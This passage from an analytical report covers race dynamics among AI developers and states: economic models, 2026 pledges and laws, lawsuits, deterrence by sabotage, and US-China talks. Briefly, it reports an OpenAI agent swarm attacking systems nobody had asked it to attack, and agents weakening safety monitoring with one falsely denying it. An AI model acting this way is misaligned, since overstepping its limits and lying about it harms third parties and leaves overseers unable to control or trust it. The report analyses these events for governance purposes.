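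Both conditions are hard to meet. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that would quickly learn of its rival's stop may wait for the rival to stop first. This problem disappears if monitoring is fast enough.

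In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again. A firm's AI is dangerous only when its capability is above a safety threshold, which safety research raises at a steady speed g. A firm's top speed is 1, which is faster than g. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Firms with equal capability can both race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

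The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium for two firms level at the safety threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

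If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The lower limit comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. A firm that paces gives up growth in its own profit but avoids some losses because its rival paces too, so it gives up only α − β on net. The upper limit applies when the rival races regardless. A firm that paces then gives up the full α, so pacing is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

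Between the limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off pacing. A rule might then succeed without heavy penalties if it led each firm to expect the other to comply. Below the lower limit, a rule would have to work against what both firms want.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its latest models for a time L can race unnoticed and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is sustainable only if L is short enough. Leading developers already use some models internally for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh see a benefit in letting outside evaluators such as METR track internal progress. This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous, but in their model teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose only once,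 whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and respond to what their rivals do.

The labs in Gan's model also choose only once, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats or reward a rival that slows down. This is one reason they race so hard. If they could do these things, they might be able to pace themselves without a common rule, though nobody has shown this for Gan's version with three or more labs.

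Whether labs slow down also depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. If it produced no new knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger. V in Gan's scenario would then be negative at every research share, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research lowers both limits. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing.

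In all these models, every competitor has the same view of how dangerous AI is. Real developers disagree widely, and one that thinks the danger is small may race even when the others would prefer to go slower. Adding competitors makes it more likely that at least one thinks this way, which gives the others less reason to hold back.

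## How companies have behaved under present rules and pledges

Game theory suggests that developers may keep racing even when all of them would prefer a common limit. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI should advance more slowly, and by the end of the month the five largest American developers had signed a safety pledge at the White House. No law required them to slow down, so their conduct since then is a rough test of how many would do so by choice.

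### What the law can stop

None of the rules now in force forbids building superintelligence. Most require developers to report on their models or let others test them.

| Rule | Main duties | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Sale in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, summarise risks from internal use | Nothing |
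| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government testing up to 30 days before release | Nothing, though testing can delay a release |
| US export controls | Get a licence before giving foreigners controlled technology | Foreign access, and in practice a whole release |

The EU AI Act has the largest penalties. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.4 billion, about the compute cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. The Commission can also order a developer to take a model off the European market. But the act exempts research and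 development before a model reaches the market, so it would barely constrain a company that built superintelligence in the United States and used it only internally.

California's law requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it covers models that the public never sees. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its May 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic took in that much every 11 minutes. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed basing a federal framework on recent and pending state laws, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

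The federal government relies on a voluntary review of new AI models. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office and introduced the voluntary review 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. By early August, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were taking part.

The government also has a stronger tool. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions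 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice, even though the executive order expressly creates no licence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what would lead it to block a model.

The Commerce Department's action interrupted sales for 19 days but did not stop Anthropic from training. Export law could allow broader restrictions, because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An order covering unreleased weights could in principle bar foreign staff from accessing them, which would slow development as well as sales.

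### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on pacing tools. That was all they asked for, so signing did not commit their employers to anything. Even if every signatory had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up about 13% of the two companies' combined staff.

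In June, Anthropic supported a pause in development, but only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, and the argument reached a much wider audience.

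On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One reason was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

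Anthropic's only unconditional promise in the essay was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's second step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. That depended on the other companies and on government support, since some forms of coordination might be illegal. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on finding ways to verify that they complied. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, but he gave no figure for how much Anthropic would slow down on its own.

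Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promises. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also urged the laboratories to coordinate, which he said would mean telling third parties how capable their models were (interview in *Microsoft AI chief*, Herrera, 2026).

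Trump objected to new safety rules and wanted companies to police themselves. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is broader than its title suggests, because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

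Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside evaluator would each check that this monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would oversee all of this and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies would also meet regularly to update their standards. The accord allows that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law, but the companies' commitment does not depend on that.

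The pledge is therefore unconditional, but it doesn't limit the speed of development or create a legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. The pledge commits companies to less than Amodei's first step, since an auditor can review controls without having a badge and a laptop. Google committed that day to audits, not to slower development, and in Gan's race model such audits would not slow anyone down. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which each own enough chips to start a frontier project, did not sign.

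The signatories left with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (both quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### October to December

Companies kept releasing new models. Meta released its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about the same as Fable 5.2. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, and Fable 5.2's score was above that trend.

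Development may have slowed despite these releases. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's essay, but a full training run can take three months before final testing, so most of the work on it had probably begun earlier. A company that delays its next training run will still have models in progress to release over the following months. A company could also stop releasing models but continue to develop them rapidly in private. To tell whether development had slowed, outsiders would need to know when each training run started and how much compute the company was using to make its models more capable.

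Anthropic disclosed one such delay on November 30, when Amodei said the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did so mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With the inputs Gan uses, a six-week delay would cut a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 10%. At the recent pace of progress, it would lower the record on Epoch AI's index by only 1.6 points, too little for outsiders to notice.

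Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei describes this experiment as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement. At present, the wait would delay the company's research very little. If a new model sped up all research as much as Fable 5 sped up the task in METR's pilot, using the older model for two weeks would set Anthropic back by two to four days. This setback would be larger if new models started to speed up research much more than the old ones do.

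OpenAI supports pacing but also has ambitious research targets. In September, it said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pacing and automation are compatible if the company uses its agents mainly for safety research, but the agents also monitor training runs and write the code that serves models.

Spending on compute also kept growing, and in November it was still rising several-fold a year at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence about the pledges, because most of the money probably went to contracts signed before September and companies also need chips to serve customers. A cancelled data centre or a smaller order for 2028 would be better evidence of their intentions.

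The accord's promises are hard to check without the auditors' reports. On October 20, three weeks after signing, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The disclosure shows that someone was checking the controls, as the accord requires, but also that the controls had not worked.

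All five developers were still building more capable systems in December 2026, so voluntary restraint had not removed any of them from the count of willing builders. Anthropic accepted some delay but offered larger limits only as part of a common arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could not tell how close the company was to that conclusion.

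### What keeps them going

A company that slows down stands to lose a lot of sales if its rivals don't, because customers can switch to a better model. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in the six months to May 2026. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

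Investors have paid for that growth in advance. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its shares began trading in November. OpenAI said it would postpone its listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the postponement did not free it from investors entirely. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without a listing to prepare for, which suggests that the stock market is not the company's main motivation.

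Companies' fear of rivals shows most clearly in the conditions they attach to their promises. Anthropic would pause if others did, and Amodei argues against stopping alone partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Distrust is just as strong within the United States. One person quoted by Scientific American in response to Anthropic's June proposal said that, leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's endorsement in September has not settled whether he would, because it included no verifiable commitment.

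Employees' concern about safety may make a company more careful while also giving it the talent to go faster. The July letter and the September resignation show that some employees want more caution, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies become more interested in a practice when candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. However, these recruits are also helping to build the next model.

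The government is a customer as well as a regulator. CFR cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which makes it less likely to punish them for going too fast. In June it showed that it will restrict who can use a model when it sees a security risk, but that is a different aim from slowing the developer down.

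These pressures overlap too much to measure separately, because investors pay for expected revenue, which depends on keeping up with rivals. Still, the companies' conditional offers fit the race models well. If the companies cared only about profit, they would have little reason to ask for a rule that limited everyone's growth, unless they thought it would hurt their competitors more.

### Earlier promises

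In May 2025, Anthropic kept an important promise by introducing the stronger protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy required for more dangerous models, before it was certain that its new model needed them. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's central promise, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that stopping would do little good while competitors carried on. Berkowitz notes that the company has gone back and forth on whether slowing down is worthwhile if others don't.

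In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. In April 2025, it weakened another commitment by allowing itself to relax some safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, it decided to slow Astra, but customers were using GPT-6 Astra by October, so the delay was short at best.

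Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and started xAI the same year. In 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and published the finished version in August.

In this small sample, companies were better at keeping promises to add safeguards or publish documents than promises that would have reduced their compute or slowed their progress. The White House accord consists almost entirely of the first kind, so the signatories may well keep most of it without slowing AI development. A promise to stop at a particular level of danger would be much more useful to regulators, but it is also the one competition gives companies the most reason to abandon.

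### Was the slowdown call sincere?

Amodei presents the call as a response to new evidence. He thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, and that current models are far more useful for safety research. He had also complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions.

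The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Scientific American quoted sceptics who had similar doubts about the June proposal, which came days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Investors can also take a warning that AI may soon improve itself as a sign of how valuable the company could become. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

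Karpf takes a position between the two. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but argues that even a sincere executive should not set the pace for an industry his own company leads. A common speed limit could preserve Anthropic's lead, whatever Amodei's reasons for wanting the limit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposed laws and accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. But he thinks the company is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even the best safety practices it hopes to spread are far from adequate, so Amodei could be sincere and still make the situation worse.

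The policies Amodei supports give some evidence of whether he is acting in Anthropic's commercial interest. He wants tighter chip controls, but so would a self-interested company, because they would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with safety rules. Neither position obviously serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law counts against him, because it would have overridden state laws more broadly. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he admitted on December 7 that this part was too broad and said the company would support the five measures in his November essay. These are risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded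 evaluators, a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, and limits on pace when a model is unsafe.

Competitors' support for the call is harder to interpret. Altman and Musk would have had good reason to reject it if it had been only a way to protect Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres, and neither man gave anything up by agreeing in public. Amodei probably believes the warning and also proposes remedies that his company can accept. Anthropic's response to a bill that would restrict it more than its rivals would be a better test of its motives than anything it has done so far.

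### A ban and a lawsuit

The pledges are not legally binding, and some lawmakers have proposed limits that would be. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the state laws, it would apply to development itself, so a company could not comply by keeping its model in-house.

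Deciding what counts as a precursor is difficult. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover systems that already exist. A narrower definition would exclude those systems but might let a developer nearly reach superintelligence before the law applied. In November, Casar made a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process most likely to produce a sudden jump in ability, but inspectors would have to decide when ordinary use of AI agents in research becomes forbidden.

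The bill has not become law. Lotz expects political power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for new restrictions are growing. But Trump could veto any ban that Congress passed, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

A court could act sooner. On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence.

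Those laws were not written for AI, and a judge might be reluctant to stop an industry of this size without clear instruction from legislators. An order against all five companies would restrain the American frontier more than any rule now in force. It would also give each company some assurance that its main domestic rivals had to stop too, which a company's own promise cannot provide. But the suit does not name Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers, so several actors with the chips for a large project could carry on. Using executives' warnings as evidence might also make companies more cautious about admitting danger in public, even when their staff are worried.

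## Whether governments would hold back

No court or inspector can force a nuclear-armed state to obey a safety rule. A government that wanted superintelligence could build it, or protect a company building it, even after signing a treaty against it. The usual argument that governments will do this is that superintelligence may bring decisive military and economic power, and no state can trust its rivals to forgo it. On this argument, a state that holds back will lose to one that doesn't.

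The argument has support in Washington. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They think a race would be a mistake for both the United States and China. Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in any state's own interest.

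### How decisive would winning be?

Superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. A state that could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would no longer have to fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to copy the leading state's advances, which would make any advantage short-lived.

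How much economic power superintelligence would bring is also uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that procurement and production would still slow the use of even brilliant ideas.

Chinese developers trail American ones by seven months on average. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, that gap would equal roughly six years of ordinary progress. This would give the leader a large military advantage, but it would still have to build the new weapons, and nuclear states have deterred opponents whose conventional forces were much better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

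Nobody can settle in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could make a government quick to use force in a crisis.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Whether a state should race also depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose two states each choose to race or hold back. On an invented scale, a state gets 100 if it wins the race and 0 if it loses. Each gets 60 if neither races, and −100 if a catastrophe strikes both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. With a chance *q* of catastrophe when one state races alone and *p* when both race, the payoffs are:

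lone racer = 100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

state that holds back against a racer = −100 × q

each state if both race = 50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

If the states think the danger is low, with *q* at 5% and *p* at 10%, they face these choices. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −5, 90 |
| A races | 90, −5 | 35, 35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 90 instead of 60 if B holds back and 35 instead of −5 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 35 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, since each gains by breaking the promise.

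A key issue for Rendall and colleagues is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. They cite *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, on this point. In the example, a less decisive victory that gave the winner 80 and the loser 40 would reduce the gain from racing alone from 30 points to 11. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but a modest penalty could change that.

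Now suppose both states think that racing is much more dangerous, with *q* at 30% and *p* at 40%.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| A races | 40, −30 | −10, −10 |

This is an assurance game. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because a 30% chance of catastrophe outweighs the prize. But if B races, A still prefers to race. Both holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria. The game becomes an assurance game when *q* reaches 20%, or 11% if victory is less decisive.

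In the assurance game with these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If both risks were five percentage points higher, A would need only 37% confidence. Imperfect inspections could therefore be useful if they made each side confident enough.

Fear of a rival, however, makes a state less willing to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A state that thought losing to its rival was as bad as a catastrophe (−100 instead of 0) would need 75% confidence before it held back.

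Both states also have to believe in the danger. If A thinks *q* is 5% and B thinks it is 30%, A will race. B will expect this and race too, because it would rather get −10 than −30. So the more cautious state can end up racing even though it hasn't changed its mind about the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than the assurance game, arguing that racing is a bad choice for everyone and that states should seek cooperation instead. In the example, racing would be a bad choice even against a racing rival if *q* were 30% and a second racer raised the danger above 53%. A government that thinks one more racer adds little danger will not accept their conclusion. Their case for negotiating is stronger because it requires only enough danger to make mutual restraint better than winning.

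### Spending the lead on safety

Some people who take the danger seriously still want the United States to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" some of that time for safety work when AI became dangerous. Amodei's proposal is partly similar. He wants democracies to slow down only as far as they can while preserving their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

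The American lead over China is long enough for a short delay, but not for the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei wants. If every American developer paused for six weeks, as Anthropic did before its latest pretraining run, they would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. To get a year or two, the United States would need China to slow down as well, or would have to build a much longer lead first.

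Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that milder rules would affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt. This seems right for audits and safety tests, which take weeks and a small share of the compute, but it doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan also relies on China not attacking first, on the United States then being able to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and on American leaders choosing to use their lead to work on safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States as easily as it could restrain one abroad.

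### Deterrence by sabotage

States might hold back without trusting each other if each could wreck the other's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches its rivals' largest AI projects. If one appears close to gaining dominance, the others sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with physical strikes on data centres or power plants. Since every state expects this response, none tries to gain dominance. The strategy relies on the same fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage that otherwise drives the race.

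In the low-danger game above, a lone racer expects 90. If successful sabotage left it with only 40, and *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, it would prefer to hold back when:

90 × (1 − s) + 40 × s < 60

This requires *s* to be above 60%, and there are several reasons to doubt that a saboteur could be so reliable. It would first have to know when to act, which is hard because even developers measure AI capabilities poorly. Satellites can detect missile silos but might miss a software breakthrough. A state that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but acting earlier would risk attacking an ordinary commercial project.

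Sabotage might also cause only a short delay. In June 2026, seven American sites each had enough chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, so an attacker would have to disable several of them. The developer could keep copies of its weights elsewhere. As AI gets better at finding flaws in software, the state with the best AI may be the hardest to hack.

Bombing data centres would do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that appears harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Sabotage is therefore most plausible at the stage when it has the least time to work.

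Supporters of MAIM propose ways to make it more stable, such as agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which response, and building large data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation. Deterrence might discourage a giant, visible project. It would be much less effective against a follower that reached superintelligence years later with a few thousand chips. Carrying out the threat could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

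### What the US government wants

Trump's stated priority is to stay ahead of China in AI. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" who described things that would not happen. Chen reports that he mentioned guardrails, but said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

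Trump's position changed little over the autumn. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, Trump said AI would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In November, he told Xi that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

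A government that wants to stay ahead need not want superintelligence as soon as possible, because it can also lead when everyone moves slowly. In principle, Trump could accept a shared limit on the pace of AI development that preserved the American lead. But he appears to think the danger is low, and a leader with that view faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which he has no reason to hold back even if he trusts his rival to do so.

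The US administration approved H200 sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it was not always racing. But on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). ChinaTalk estimates that rented data centres supplied over a third of the compute available to China, so the new rules could matter more than the earlier restrictions on sales if the department enforces them.

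Technology companies have encouraged the idea of a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Both men had a financial interest in the policies they wanted, though that doesn't make them wrong about China. Within two months of the advertisement, Wang had also co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

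### Does China want superintelligence?

China's main official plans are about using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products and public services. It sets targets of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. These targets favor cheap, reliable models that many businesses can use, and China could meet them without building superintelligence.

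China's official warnings about advanced AI have become stronger. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That month, China's economic planning agency also promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

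The essay is evidence of what party members may now discuss, but it does not order anyone to stop anything. China also has reason to emphasise the danger in public, since international limits would mostly restrain the Americans, who are ahead. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Amodei of fear-mongering after he called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. These statements suggest that China might reject a slowdown that kept it permanently behind the United States, even if its leaders took the danger seriously.

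China's treatment of imported chips is better evidence of its intentions than its statements are. A state racing to build superintelligence within a year or two would presumably take every good chip it could get, yet China left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes the lack of Chinese orders to an effort to build up the country's own chip industry, which he considers many years behind (AsiaOne). This could mean that China is not racing, or that it is preparing for a longer race in which depending on American suppliers would be too risky.

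Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek was founded to pursue AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as a goal. The Chinese government has not stopped them. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. They also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

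On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants widespread use of AI and independence from foreign chips. But little is publicly known about any secret programmes. The evidence also comes from a period when Chinese companies are behind, and the government would be more tempted to pursue superintelligence if one of them were about to take the lead.

### The Trump-Xi talks

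Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing, ended without a signed agreement on AI guardrails, according to Stan (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

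The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and an AI incident channel.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account below comes from the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

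| Subject of the November meeting | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Both leaders agreed that people must take part in any major military action involving AI | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |
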